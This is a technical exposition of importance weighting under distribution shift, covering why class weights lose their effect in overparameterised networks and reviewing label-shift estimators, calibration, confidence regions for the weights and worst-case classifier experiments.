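Large neural networks can also fit every training label, without needing a vanishing penalty. In *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, Byrd and Lipton (2019) tested whether importance weights still affect these networks.

Their main experiment used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. They trained a convolutional network to distinguish cats from dogs using 5,000 images of each, and multiplied the loss for one class by a factor between 1 and 1/256. This gave 17 settings, from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. They trained each network for 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data), repeated each setting with nine random initialisations, and recorded how many test images the networks labelled as dogs. The test images included cats, dogs, the eight other classes and 1,000 images of random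 noise.

Early in training, networks trained with more weight on dogs labelled many more images as dogs. This effect then faded, and after enough epochs the weights had no clear relation to the share of images labelled as dogs. Test accuracy on cats and dogs was between 80% and 85% throughout.

The networks' labels for individual images also came to agree. On average, 82% of the 17 settings gave the same label to a test image, compared with 78% of networks that differed only in their initialisation. The first figure is slightly inflated because Byrd and Lipton took a majority vote of nine networks for each setting, which removes some of the randomness. Even so, a weight of 256 seems to have affected the predictions no more than the random starting point did.

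They then varied the training method:

- **L2 regularisation**, a penalty on the squared size of the network's parameters, preserved part of the weights' effect.
- **Dropout**, which switches off a random half of the hidden units at each training step, did not.
- **Batch normalisation**, which rescales the signals between layers, also preserved some effect. A residual network (a deeper design with shortcuts between layers) still responded to the weights after 1,000 epochs, but stopped doing so without batch normalisation. Byrd and Lipton could not explain this.
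- **Removing examples** of one class changed the predictions, and giving that class correspondingly larger weights did not undo the change. They suggest removing examples as an alternative to weighting when data are plentiful. Imitating a ratio of 256:1 this way would leave only about 20 of the 5,000 images in one class.

In one experiment, Byrd and Lipton fine-tuned BERT, a pretrained language model, to decide whether two sentences have the same meaning. The weights' effect faded again, but with the more extreme weights the predictions took more than 100 epochs to settle. People usually fine-tune BERT for three or four epochs, so the weights would still affect the result, by an amount that depends on when training stops.

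### Why the effect fades

Byrd and Lipton took their hypothesis from a proof by Soudry and colleagues about linear classifiers. Suppose that some line separates the two classes perfectly. Multiplying all the parameters by a constant above 1 then makes every prediction more confident and reduces the log loss, so the loss has no minimum and the parameters keep growing. For an example with a large margin m, the log loss is close to exp(−m), and a weight w changes it to

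w exp(−m) = exp(−(m − log w)).

A weight of 256 thus has the same effect as subtracting log 256 ≈ 5.5 from the margin. This matters a great deal when margins are around 5, but less as they grow. In the limit, the boundary is the same for any weights: the maximum-margin line, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes.

Two examples are enough to show this. Put a positive example with weight 256 at x = 1 and a negative example with weight 1 at x = −1, and let the score be ax + b. With the loss exp(−m) and very small steps from a = b = 0, one can solve for the path of gradient descent exactly. After training time t (the number of steps times their size), the two margins satisfy

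exp(a + b) = 1 + 512t  and  exp(a − b) = 1 + 2t.

The boundary is at −b/a, and the maximum-margin boundary is at 0.

| Training time t | Boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.70 |
| 100 | −0.34 |
| 10,000 | −0.22 |
| 1,000,000 | −0.16 |

The intercept b settles at half of log 256, about 2.8. The slope a grows without limit, but only like log t, so the fading is very slow.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) generalize this calculation in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*. They prove that for a linear classifier on separable data, the weights change neither the limit of training nor the rate of convergence, which is 1/log t after t steps. Halving this bound on the distance from the limit therefore requires squaring the number of steps.

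The weights do change the constant in front of the rate. This constant is smaller when the examples closest to the maximum-margin boundary have large weights, so such weights speed up training. This supports using weights to help optimisation, but importance weights depend on how common an input or class is in the target, so they need not be large near the boundary.

Xu and colleagues extend the first step of the argument, that the parameters keep growing whatever the importance weights are, to networks. They require a loss with an exponential tail and a network whose output scales with a power of its parameters, which rules out intercept terms. They also derive a bound on the target error that does depend on the importance weights, because real training stops after finitely many steps. Their reply therefore explains Byrd and Lipton's observation more than it disputes it.

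### What keeps the weights effective

Weights keep their effect on a linear classifier when no line separates the training data. Xu and colleagues split such data into a part that a line can separate and a part that no line can. On the second part, the weighted loss has a single finite minimum whose position depends on the weights, so the weights permanently shift the boundary.

A penalty on the parameters has a similar effect, because it stops them from growing. Adding λ(a² + b²) to the loss in the two-example problem gives a final boundary of −0.32 for λ = 0.001 and −0.55 for λ = 0.1. This agrees with Byrd and Lipton's finding for L2 regularisation, and with dropout's lack of effect, since dropout doesn't penalise large parameters. It also illustrates their main complaint. The weights are supposed to reflect how common each class is in the target, but how far they move the boundary depends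 on λ or, with early stopping, on when training stops, and analysts choose both for other reasons.

Another option is a loss with a polynomial tail, such as one that falls like 1/m² for large margins. Multiplying this loss by w gives

w/m² = 1/(m/√w)²,

so the weight divides the margin by a constant instead of subtracting one, and growth in the margins does not cancel it. In the two-example problem, gradient descent makes the positive example's margin 256^(1/4) = 4 times the negative one's, and the boundary stays at −0.6 however long training continues. With a loss that falls like 1/m, it would stay at about −0.73. The weights remain effective, but the size of their effect now depends on the shape of the loss, so this doesn't fully answer the complaint either.

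Whether the fading does any harm depends on the labels. If the photographs are clear enough to determine their labels, the best classifier is the same for every class ratio, so ignoring the weights does little harm. This no longer holds if some labels are random. Byrd and Lipton repeated the experiment after flipping 5% of the training labels in each class. If dogs count 256 times as much as cats, the weighted odds that a cat photograph is labeled "dog" are 256 × 0.05 to 0.95, or about 13 to 1. The classifier that best matches the weighted labels therefore calls every image a dog, as it does for any ratio above 19:1. The weights again had little effect on the networks' final predictions.

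These networks could fit the flipped labels too, so their failure to respond to the weights is not evidence that they had learned the true p(y|x). A network that has memorised a wrong label gives it a probability near 1, when the true probability is 5%. Correcting such probabilities afterwards with Bayes' rule would not work well either. The argument for unweighted training requires a model flexible enough to represent the true p(y|x) and a training method that finds it. Fitting every training label guarantees only that the model is flexible enough.

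## Label shift: estimating class weights from a classifier's errors

Byrd and Lipton set their class weights by hand, but an analyst who faces a real label shift has to estimate the weights from unlabelled target inputs. Estimating them is easier than under covariate shift, where w(x) is an unknown function of possibly hundreds of pixels or measurements. Under label shift, the analyst needs only one number per class, w(y) = q(y)/p(y).

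If the source contains every class that occurs in the target, these weights are also bounded, since a class's weight can't exceed 1/p(y). With ten equally common source classes, no weight is above 10 and the mean squared weight is at most 10, so 1,000 examples have an effective sample size of at least 100. In the disease example, where prevalence rises from 0.1% to 5%, the sick have a weight of 50, but the mean squared weight is only 3.4, so the 100,000 source patients have an effective sample size of about 29,000.

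The target labels are unobserved, so the analyst can count only the labels that a classifier predicts, some of which are wrong. The labelled source data show how often the classifier mistakes each class for each of the others, and these error rates are enough to correct the counts.

### Black box shift estimation

Lipton and colleagues named their method black box shift estimation because it uses only a classifier's outputs. Write ŷ for the label that a fixed classifier predicts. Under label shift, the inputs within each class have the same distribution in the source and the target, so the classifier makes the same errors on them:

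q(ŷ = i | y = j) = p(ŷ = i | y = j).

The share of target inputs that the classifier assigns to class i is then

q(ŷ = i) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i | y = j) q(j) = Σⱼ p(ŷ = i, y = j) w(j),

where the last step multiplies and divides by p(j). The joint probabilities on the right are the entries of the confusion matrix C. Writing μ for the list of predicted class frequencies on the target gives

**μ = C w**, so **w = C⁻¹ μ**.

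The analyst estimates C from labelled source examples that the classifier did not train on, estimates μ by counting predictions on the target, and solves k linear equations.

Suppose that half of the source examples are positive, and that the classifier labels 90% of the positives and 20% of the negatives as positive. If it labels 41% of the target inputs as positive, the equations are

0.45 w₊ + 0.10 w₋ = 0.41  and  0.05 w₊ + 0.40 w₋ = 0.59.

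The solution is w₊ = 0.6 for positives and w₋ = 1.4 for negatives, so 30% of the target is positive. With two classes, we can also get this share directly by subtracting the false positive rate from the share of the target predicted positive, then dividing by the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, which gives (0.41 − 0.20)/0.70 = 0.30.

In an example from Lipton and colleagues, a pneumonia classifier flags 5% of patients in January, and they suspect that the true rate is higher. If the classifier detects 60% of the sick and wrongly flags 0.04% of the healthy, it flags 0.1% of patients when the prevalence is 0.1%. When it flags 5%, the implied prevalence is (0.05 − 0.0004)/(0.6 − 0.0004), or about 8.3%.

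The classifier can be biased or inaccurate, because C accounts for its errors. Besides label shift itself, the method requires that the source contain every target class and that C be invertible. Under these conditions, the estimated weights converge to the true ones as both samples grow. Lipton and colleagues learned after submitting their paper that epidemiologists had used a similar estimator since the 1960s, though without these guarantees for high-dimensional inputs.

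With two classes, C is invertible unless the true and false positive rates are equal. Lipton and colleagues remark that the condition typically holds when the classifier predicts each class more often for its own members than for members of any other class. With four or more classes, C can fail to be invertible even then. For example, a classifier might be right half the time on each of four classes, splitting its errors on classes 1 and 2 evenly between labels 3 and 4, and its errors on classes 3 and 4 evenly between labels 1 and 2. A target with equal numbers from classes 1 and 2 then produces each label 25% of the time, and so does a target with equal numbers from classes 3 and 4. No amount of data would let the analyst distinguish the two targets by their predicted labels. The analyst can check the estimated matrix for this problem before using it.

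Rare classes often cause the same failure. In the disease example with one symptom, the most probable label is always "healthy", so the predicted labels contain no information. Averaging the predicted probabilities instead of counting labels solves this. The average predicted probability of disease is 0.522% among the sick, 0.100% among the healthy and 0.121% in the target. The target average lies 5% of the way from the healthy average to the sick one, so the prevalence is 5%, although all three averages are below 1%.

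### How a weak classifier magnifies sampling error

In the two-class example, an error of 0.02 in the predicted share of 41% changes the estimated share of positives by 0.02/0.70, or about 0.03. If the classifier labels 55% of positives and 45% of negatives as positive, the same error changes the estimate by 0.02/0.10 = 0.2, for example from 30% to 50%. The method still works with such a classifier, but its estimates are much more sensitive to sampling error.

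With more classes, the smallest singular value of C, σ_min, plays the part of the difference between the two rates. It is the smallest factor by which multiplying by C can change the length of a vector. If C is known and the analyst only has to estimate μ, then

‖ŵ − w‖ ≤ ‖μ̂ − μ‖/σ_min.

σ_min is about 0.35 for the classifier with rates of 90% and 20%, and 0.05 for the one with rates of 55% and 45%. A perfect classifier has a diagonal confusion matrix, so its σ_min is the proportion of the rarest class, which is 0.5 here.

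Lipton and colleagues prove a bound that also allows for errors in C. For n labelled source examples and m target inputs, with probability very close to 1,

**‖ŵ − w‖² ≤ (c/σ_min²) · [‖w‖² log n/n + k log m/m]**.

(They call σ_min an eigenvalue, but the proof uses the singular value.) The first term in the bracket comes from estimating C and grows with the size of the weights. The second comes from counting predictions on the target.

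The bound is more useful for showing which factors affect the error than for predicting its size. It applies only when n exceeds 80 log n/σ_min², which is about 5,800 examples for the better classifier and about 414,000 for the weaker one. The proof gives c = 80. With 10,000 examples of each kind and the better classifier, the bound on the distance between the estimated and true weights is 1.6. Ignoring the shift by setting both weights to 1 would give a distance of only 0.57. The real error would be far smaller than either, because sampling error in the predicted share would typically be about half a percentage point.

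### Testing for a shift

The same equation provides a test for whether the class proportions have changed. Lipton and colleagues show that if label shift holds and C is invertible, q(y) = p(y) exactly when the classifier's predicted labels have the same frequencies on both samples. The analyst can therefore apply a standard two-sample test to the predicted labels, which are a single variable, rather than to high-dimensional inputs, where such tests lose power quickly.

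A better classifier makes the test more sensitive. With 1,000 inputs from each distribution, the classifier with rates of 90% and 20% predicts 55% positives on the source and 41% on the target, which are more than six standard errors apart. The weaker classifier predicts 50% and 48%, which are less than one standard error apart. The test cannot distinguish label shift from covariate shift, since either can change the predictions.

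### Shrinking uncertain weights

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues address the cases where the confusion matrix is close to singular or the samples are small. The inverse of an estimated matrix can then be wildly wrong, and the analyst might do better with no weights at all. Their method, regularised learning under label shifts (RLLS), estimates the difference between the weights and 1,

θ = w − 1,

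which is zero when there is no shift. Subtracting the predicted frequencies on the source from μ gives the change in predicted frequencies, b, and the equation μ = Cw becomes b = Cθ. In the two-class example, the predicted share of positives falls by 14 points, so b is (−0.14, 0.14) and θ is (−0.4, 0.4).

RLLS does not solve this equation exactly. It chooses

**θ̂ = the θ that minimises ‖Ĉθ − b̂‖ + Δ‖θ‖**,

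where Δ is meant to be an upper limit on the error in Ĉ. Neither length is squared, because Azizzadenesheli and colleagues were concerned that a squared penalty would shrink large shifts too much.

This means the penalty tends to either leave the estimate unchanged or set it to zero. Moving away from the exact solution by a vector v increases the first term by at least σ_min‖v‖ and reduces the penalty by at most Δ‖v‖. So if Δ is smaller than the σ_min of the estimated matrix, the exact solution minimises the objective, and RLLS gives the same weights as black box shift estimation. For the weaker classifier, any Δ below 0.05 leaves the estimate unchanged and any Δ above 0.05 sets it to zero. With 1,000 labelled examples, the theory puts Δ at about 0.10, so RLLS would set the weaker classifier's estimate to zero and leave the better classifier's unchanged. Azizzadenesheli and colleagues found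 that a hundredth of the theoretical value worked better in their experiments. They suggest tuning Δ, although the smaller value makes the guarantee much looser.

The guarantee for the estimate is

‖θ̂ − θ‖ ≤ (2/σ_min) · (Δ‖θ‖ + Δ_b),

where Δ_b is a limit on the error in b̂. Both limits shrink like one over the square root of the sample size. Unlike the bound for black box shift estimation, this one requires no minimum sample size, and the part that depends on the target sample does not grow with the number of classes. It also contains ‖θ‖ instead of ‖w‖. In the example these are 0.57 and 1.52, and with no shift ‖θ‖ is zero.

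In a second step, the analyst can shrink the estimate further and train with the weights

**ŵ = 1 + λθ̂**, for some λ between 0 and 1.

At λ = 0 training is unweighted, and at λ = 1 it uses the estimated weights in full. At λ = 0.5 the weights in the example are 0.8 and 1.2, which are correct for a target with 40% positives, halfway between the source proportion and the estimated target proportion.

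### The bound on target loss

Azizzadenesheli and colleagues also bound the target loss of the classifier that the analyst finally trains. They set aside part of the labelled data for estimating the weights and use the other n′ examples for training. For losses between 0 and 1, and up to constant factors, with probability at least 1 − 2δ,

**excess target loss ≤ ε_train + (1 − λ)‖θ‖ + λ ε_θ**.

The first term, ε_train, is the error that would remain if the analyst knew the true weights. One part of it measures how flexible the class of predictors is. The other part is the smaller of

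M√(log(2/δ)/n′)  and  2M log(2/δ)/n′ + √(2V log(2/δ)/n′),

where M is the largest class weight and V is the mean squared weight under the source. (The displayed definition of V equates a mean under the target with a sum that is really the mean under the source. The proof uses the source version. In the two-class example the source mean is 1.16 and the target mean is 1.48.) As in the bounds of Cortes and colleagues for known weights, the second expression can be much smaller when the largest weights belong to rare classes.

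The other two terms come from using the wrong weights. Since the loss is at most 1, replacing w with ŵ changes the difference in weighted loss between two predictors by at most ‖ŵ − w‖, which is at most (1 − λ)‖θ‖ + λ‖θ̂ − θ‖. The term (1 − λ)‖θ‖ is the error from ignoring part of the shift, and more data does not reduce it. The term λε_θ, where ε_θ bounds ‖θ̂ − θ‖, accounts for noise in the estimate. It shrinks as the samples grow and is large when σ_min is small.

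Both terms are worst-case values. If the photographs are clear enough to determine their labels, a sufficiently flexible network may perform almost as well when it ignores the shift, but the bound still includes ‖θ‖.

The bound is a straight line in λ, so its minimum is always at 0 or 1. This leads to a rule for when to trust the weights. The analyst names the largest shift to guard against, θ_max, and sets λ = 1 only if

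**m ≥ 1/[θ_max² (σ_min − 1/√n)²]**.

Otherwise λ is 0 and training is unweighted. The rule omits logarithmic terms and applies only when σ_min is larger than 1/√n. With n = 1,000 and θ_max = 0.57, the better classifier needs about 32 target inputs before the rule uses its weights, and the weaker one needs about 9,300. With 400 or fewer labelled examples, the rule would not use the weaker classifier's weights for any number of target inputs. The analyst also has to estimate σ_min, for instance from the estimated confusion matrix.

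Azizzadenesheli and colleagues suggest an intermediate λ when the number of target inputs is only slightly above the threshold, because θ_max may overstate the real shift. An intermediate λ can also lower the mean squared error, a benefit the bound does not reflect because it adds the two errors. If θ̂ is right on average and has a mean squared error of v, the λ that minimizes mean squared error is ‖θ‖²/(‖θ‖² + v), which lies strictly between 0 and 1 whenever there is a shift and some noise. For example, the best λ is one half when v equals ‖θ‖².

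### Maximum likelihood by repeated correction

Saerens and colleagues, whose correction rule needs the new class proportions, also had a method for estimating them. Under label shift, the density of target inputs is

q(x) = Σ_y q(y) p(x|y) = p(x) Σ_y w(y) p(y|x).

The factor p(x) doesn't depend on the weights. The most likely weights for a set of target inputs x′ⱼ are therefore those that maximise

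**Σⱼ log[Σ_y w(y) p(y|x′ⱼ)]**,

subject to w(y) ≥ 0 and Σ_y p(y) w(y) = 1. This function is concave, so an algorithm that climbs it can't get stuck at a false peak. Saerens and colleagues used expectation maximisation, which alternates between two steps:

1. Correct the probabilities for every target input with Bayes' rule, as if the current estimate of the class proportions were right. The first estimate is the source proportions.
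2. Average the corrected probabilities over the target inputs, and use the averages as the new estimate.

Suppose the analyst knows only the predicted labels in the two-class example. On the balanced source, 81.8% of inputs predicted positive and 11.1% of those predicted negative are truly positive. In the target, 41% of predictions are positive, so the weighted average of these two figures gives a first estimate of 40.1% positives. Further rounds give 35.3%, 32.9% and 31.6%, and the estimate settles at 30%, which matches the solution of the equations.

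The two methods differ when the counts are inconsistent with the classifier's error rates. If the classifier labelled 15% of the target inputs as positive, below its false positive rate of 20%, solving the equations would give an estimate of −7% positives. The likelihood method would give zero, because it doesn't allow negative weights.

### Why the probabilities have to be calibrated

The likelihood method assumes that the classifier's probabilities are correct. Suppose the source is balanced, the target has 10% positives, and a classifier is right 80% of the time on each class but always reports 95% confidence in its label. The classifier labels 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 90% = 26% of the target as positive. Using the reported confidence, the likelihood method estimates that (0.26 − 0.05)/0.90, or 23%, are positive. More target inputs reduce the variance of this estimate but not its bias. Solving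 the equations with the true error rates gives (0.26 − 0.20)/0.60 = 10%.

In general, if a is the true accuracy, c the reported confidence and α the true share of positives, the error in this example is

(c − a)(1 − 2α)/(2c − 1).

Garg, Wu and colleagues (2020) derive an expression of this form for two overlapping normal distributions in *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*. The error grows with both the miscalibration and the size of the shift, so the method is least accurate when the analyst most needs it. The error is zero when the target is balanced like the source.

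A classifier is calibrated if, among all inputs that receive a given list of class probabilities, the classes occur in those proportions. Garg and colleagues prove that the likelihood method converges to the true weights if the classifier is calibrated on the source and the confusion matrix of its averaged probabilities is invertible. Calibrating each class's probability separately is not enough. The classifier does not have to output the true p(y|x), since it can be calibrated and still ignore much of the information in x. The invertibility condition excludes the extreme case of a classifier that gives every input the source proportions, which is calibrated but does not distinguish between classes.

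Neural networks are often badly calibrated, so analysts usually adjust their probabilities after training, using held-out source data. Garg and colleagues use bias-corrected temperature scaling, which rescales the network's scores by a common factor and adds a constant for each class. They took it from Alexandari and colleagues, who found that the likelihood method did worse than black box shift estimation when it used a network's raw probabilities, but better when it used the adjusted ones.

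Garg and colleagues divide the error of the likelihood method into two parts. The first comes from the limited number of target inputs, m, and shrinks like 1/√m. The second is proportional to the remaining calibration error, and more target inputs don't reduce it. If the form of the adjustment can achieve perfect calibration, the second part shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of held-out source examples.

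### What the confusion matrix throws away

Both methods are versions of one procedure. Any summary z of an input, such as its predicted label or its list of probabilities, has the same distribution within each class in the source and the target. The weights must therefore satisfy

q(z) = Σ_y p(z, y) w(y) for every value of z.

The analyst has to choose a summary z and a way to solve these equations. Black box shift estimation uses the predicted label as z and solves the equations by inverting a matrix. The likelihood method uses the list of probabilities as z and maximises the likelihood, which minimises the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sides.

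Using a confusion matrix is a coarse kind of calibration. It replaces the classifier's probabilities with the class frequencies in the source data for each predicted label, such as the 81.8% and 11.1% above. These frequencies are calibrated by construction, which is why black box shift estimation works with a badly calibrated network. But it treats all inputs with the same predicted label alike, whether the network gave that label a probability of 51% or 99%. Garg and colleagues found that with this coarse calibration, the likelihood method performed about as well as black box shift estimation, so its advantage comes from the finer probabilities and not from the likelihood.

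Using only predicted labels instead of the full probabilities loses more information under some shifts than others. Suppose the inputs of two classes follow N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), the source is balanced, and the analyst knows these distributions exactly. If the target is also balanced, using only predicted labels requires about 1.2 times as many target inputs to estimate the class proportions equally well. If the first class makes up 1% of the target, it requires about 4.7 times as many. False positives for that class then greatly outnumber true positives, and the few inputs with a very high probability of belonging to it carry most of the information.

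Finer calibration needs more labelled data, however, and an analyst with few held-out examples can overfit the adjustment. Black box shift estimation is safer when the classifier's probabilities may be miscalibrated and there is little data to correct them.

### Confidence regions for the weights

All these methods produce a single estimate of the weights. The error bounds for black box shift estimation and RLLS contain unspecified constants or unknown quantities, so an analyst can't use them to compute an interval for a particular dataset. Li, Han and Ma (2026), in *From Matrix Inversion to Constraints*, construct a region that contains all the true weights at once with a chosen probability. This guarantee holds for any sample size and doesn't require a calibrated classifier.

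They start with an ordinary confidence interval for each entry of C and each predicted frequency in μ. With k classes there are k² + k of these, or 110 for ten classes. If the chances that the individual intervals miss add up to δ, then all of them are right at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Write C_low and C_high for the matrices of lower and upper limits, and μ_low and μ_high for the corresponding limits on the frequencies. Since weights can't be negative, replacing every entry of C by its upper limit can only increase Cw, and replacing it by its lower limit can only decrease it. The true weights must therefore satisfy

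**C_high w ≥ μ_low,  C_low w ≤ μ_high,  w ≥ 0**.

Li and colleagues also prove the converse, that for any w meeting these constraints, some matrix and some frequencies within the intervals satisfy Cw = μ exactly. The intervals alone therefore cannot give a smaller region. To find the range of a single weight, the analyst minimises and maximises it subject to the constraints, which takes two linear programs per class.

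In the two-class example with 1,000 source examples and 1,000 target inputs, a 95% region (using normal approximations for the six intervals) allows weights of 0.31 to 0.90 for positives and 1.11 to 1.73 for negatives. Neither range includes 1, so the analyst can conclude that the proportions have changed. Large-sample theory would give a narrower approximate 95% interval of about 0.48 to 0.72 for the positive weight alone. The region is wider partly because its guarantee covers both weights and does not rely on large samples. It also allows all six quantities to be at their least favourable limits together, and it ignores the constraint that the entries of C add up to one. Li and colleagues note that using this constraint could shrink the region, but the result might no longer be convex or have a simple description.

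An earlier method by Si and colleagues (2023) starts from the same intervals and solves the equations by Gaussian elimination, replacing each number with its interval. The method can use an entry of C at its upper limit in one step and at its lower limit in another, although the true entry has only one value. Li and colleagues give a small example in which interval elimination puts the lower limit of a weight at 1/9 ≈ 0.111, but the lowest weight that any single matrix within the intervals produces is 2/17 ≈ 0.118.

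The new intervals are provably never wider than those from elimination. The gap is small with two classes but compounds with each elimination step. In simulations, the intervals from elimination were on average about 1.2 times as long as the new ones with two classes and nearly 2,000 times as long with 200 or more. For 500 classes, the linear programs took 1.7 seconds and elimination took about a quarter of a second.

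The guarantee assumes that label shift holds exactly. The region is the smallest only given the intervals used to build it. Those intervals are computed from predicted labels, so the region loses the same information as black box shift estimation does.

The region can be used in conformal prediction, which gives each input a set of possible labels that contains the true one with a chosen probability. Under label shift, the standard method needs the true class weights, and with estimated weights its sets can contain the true label less often than they should. Li and colleagues calculate the threshold for including a label under every choice of weights in the region and use the most cautious one. If the standard method with the true weights omits the true label with probability at most α, and the region omits the true weights with probability at most δ, the new sets contain the true label with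 probability at least 1 − α − δ. A smaller region never makes the sets larger, so tighter limits on the weights lead to more informative predictions. Finding the most cautious threshold exactly can take too much computation for the full region, and the random search that Li and colleagues used in their experiments does not have the 1 − α − δ guarantee. The threshold can be calculated exactly for the box formed by the separate ranges of the weights, but the resulting sets are larger.

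## What worst-case prediction gains and gives up in experiments

An RBA classifier can have a lower log loss on the target than other classifiers because it has learned more about the labels, or only because it is less confident, which reduces the loss from its mistakes. Two comparisons help distinguish these explanations. A classifier's probabilities are useful only to the extent that its log loss is below that of a uniform guess, which is log₂ k bits for k classes. Accuracy, the share of inputs whose most probable label is correct, ignores confidence, so it shows whether one classifier picks better labels than another.

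### Four datasets with two classes

Liu and Ziebart's 2014 experiments used four datasets from the UCI repository, a public collection for testing learning methods. The tasks included distinguishing poisonous mushrooms from edible ones and deciding whether X has won a game of tic-tac-toe. They reduced every task to two classes, so a uniform guess has a log loss of 1 bit. For each dataset, they drew 50 pairs of source and target samples. The target samples were unbiased, but each source sample came mostly from a random part of the input space, which often made one class much more common than the other. All three classifiers used the same features, based on the input variables and their squares.

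Their reply to the reviewers at NIPS, which accepted the paper, gives average losses for these tasks. The reply describes a rerun with unbiased target samples, so the published averages may differ slightly.

| Dataset | RBA | Unweighted logistic regression | Weighted logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.95 | 3.90 | 2.98 |
| Car | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.25 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 0.97 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
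| Nursery | 0.61 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

RBA beat the uniform guess on all four datasets, while both kinds of logistic regression did worse than the guess on three. But RBA's margin over the guess was only 0.05 bits on Mushroom and 0.03 bits on tic-tac-toe. Its loss of 0.95 bits on Mushroom is what a classifier would have if it always gave the true label a probability of about 52%. A NIPS reviewer objected that in most cases the method was "only marginally better" than a uniform prediction, and asked whether the shifts had made the problem too difficult. The authors replied that even a small, statistically significant margin is hard to achieve on tasks where other methods do worse than guessing, and that real systems need predictors that can answer "I don't know".

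RBA avoided a large loss on Mushroom, but so would a uniform guess that ignored the data. A uniform guess is also easy to beat when the classes are unequal. X wins about 65% of the boards in the full tic-tac-toe dataset, and always predicting a 65% chance of a win for X would give a loss of 0.93 bits, less than RBA's 0.97, though an analyst with a biased source sample would not know that percentage. Car is better evidence for RBA, because its loss there was well below those of both the uniform guess and the competing methods.

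On the Nursery dataset, RBA's caution was unnecessary and raised its loss by 0.21 bits. Liu and Ziebart explain that the assumptions built into logistic regression tended to hold in both distributions, so extrapolating from the source worked. Results also varied within the Car dataset, where the weighted classifier had a lower loss than RBA in some of the 50 pairs of samples but a much higher loss in many others.

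### Kernel RBA beside a uniform guess

Liu and colleagues tested the kernel version on six tasks. For three UCI datasets (Vehicle, Segment and Sat), they split the examples at the mean of one variable, drew 200 target examples at random from one part, and drew 200 source examples from a small region of the other. For Abalone, a shellfish dataset, the source contained infants and the target adults. The last two tasks were distinguishing 3 from 8 and 7 from 9 in MNIST digits. These used 2,000 clean training images and 2,000 test images with added random noise (mean 0.2, standard deviation 0.5). They repeated the synthetic and MNIST experiments 20 times.

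All three kernel methods used a second-order polynomial kernel. The table gives average log loss in bits, with accuracy in brackets.

| Dataset | Uniform guess | Kernel RBA | Unweighted kernel | Weighted kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle | 2.00 | 1.92 (38%) | 16.41 (37%) | 87.69 (33%) |
| Segment | 2.81 | 2.53 (71%) | 9.62 (70%) | 83.75 (37%) |
| Sat | 2.81 | 2.44 (33%) | 205.27 (30%) | 111.57 (28%) |
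| Abalone | 1.585 | 1.58 (46%) | 8.52 (43%) | 6.91 (42%) |
| MNIST, 7 against 9 | 1.00 | 0.42 (87%) | 0.44 (85%) | 0.49 (86%) |
| MNIST, 3 against 8 | 1.00 | 0.39 (88%) | 0.46 (86%) | 0.41 (86%) |

On Vehicle, kernel RBA's loss was 14.5 bits lower than that of unweighted training but only 0.08 bits lower than that of a uniform guess, so nearly all of its advantage over unweighted training came from avoiding confident mistakes. The same is true of Segment, Sat and Abalone. On Abalone, its probabilities were on average barely better than a uniform guess. Liu and colleagues suggest that kernels improved on linear RBA less there because the shift may have been smaller. But under a small shift, RBA and unweighted training should give similar predictions, and their losses on Abalone were far apart, at 1.58 and 8.52 bits.

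The accuracies support this reading. Kernel RBA was more accurate than unweighted kernel training on every dataset, but only by one to three percentage points, and its predictions were far less confident.

Worst-case prediction sometimes outperformed weighted training. On Segment, weighting reduced accuracy from 70% to 37%, and kernel RBA avoided this loss. Training on unweighted data avoided it too, so the worst-case approach does not account for the whole difference.

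Results on the Segment dataset also show that RBA can be very underconfident. A classifier that is right 71% of the time, always gives its chosen label a probability of 71%, and divides the remaining 29% evenly among the other six labels would have a log loss of 1.62 bits. Kernel RBA had the same accuracy but a loss of 2.53 bits, because its probabilities understated how often its labels were right. The unweighted classifier was overconfident, with an accuracy of 70% and a loss of 9.62 bits. An analyst without target labels could not have known to set the confidence at 71%, but the comparison shows how much better a confidence level between those of the two methods could do.

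### Noisy digits

On each MNIST task, kernel RBA's loss was only 0.02 bits lower than that of the better of its rivals. The MNIST results look best for RBA because its losses were far below 1 bit, but its rivals' losses were also far below 1 bit.

With linear features, correcting for the shift mattered more. On 7 against 9, accuracy was 71% for unweighted logistic regression, 83% for the weighted version and 86% for RBA. On 3 against 8, the figures were 75%, 85% and 87%. The gains may partly reflect how Liu and colleagues chose the penalty on the parameters. For unweighted training they used ordinary cross-validation, which judged each penalty on clean images, and for the other two methods they used importance-weighted cross-validation.

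These results also depend on an inexact ratio. Clean MNIST images contain many pixels that are exactly zero, while an image with continuous noise has practically none, so the source could never produce a noisy image. The true r(x) would then be zero throughout the target, and an exact RBA classifier would guess uniformly, with a loss of 1 bit. Kernel RBA had a loss of about 0.4 bits because it used a smoother ratio, estimated by a regularised logistic regression that separated source from target. The experiment therefore shows that moderate caution can work well on noisy digits, but it doesn't show that the minimax solution does.

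### How much depended on the penalty

Comparisons of log loss under a large shift are very sensitive to regularisation. In the 2014 experiments, both kinds of logistic regression often had extremely high losses unless their parameters were heavily penalised. For RBA, Liu and Ziebart used only a mild penalty that matched the sampling error in the source averages.

They told the NIPS reviewers that they had reported the other methods with the best choice of regularisation, which they called extremely favourable to those methods. They can't have used the best possible penalty for each dataset, because logistic regression would then have had a loss of at most 1.00 on Mushroom instead of 3.90. As they note in the paper, a large enough penalty drives every parameter to zero and brings any of the three methods to a loss of 1 bit.

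In practice, though, an analyst has no target labels for finding out that such a heavy penalty is needed. Importance-weighted cross-validation helps little because it relies on a few heavily weighted examples. RBA's penalty can be chosen from source data alone, and this practical advantage may matter more than the averages in the tables.

The competing methods' losses can change a lot with the experimental setup. In a second set of experiments, from their 2017 paper on general losses, Liu and Ziebart rescaled all features to between 0 and 1, created the shifts by a different procedure and used 100 training examples. On Vehicle, linear logistic regression had a loss of 2.82 bits without weights and 2.59 with them. In the kernel paper, the same two methods had losses of 8.15 and 4.94 on this dataset, even with 200 training examples. RBA's loss changed much less, from 1.94 to 1.82. Because the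 sampling also differed, the comparison does not isolate the effect of rescaling.

An analyst can also prevent losses of 80 or 200 bits simply by averaging a classifier's probabilities with uniform ones. With k classes, the true label then always gets a probability of at least 1/(2k), so the loss can't exceed log₂ k + 1 bits. On Sat this would reduce a loss of 205 bits to at most 3.81 without changing any predicted labels. Comparing RBA with a classifier adjusted this way would be a harder test.

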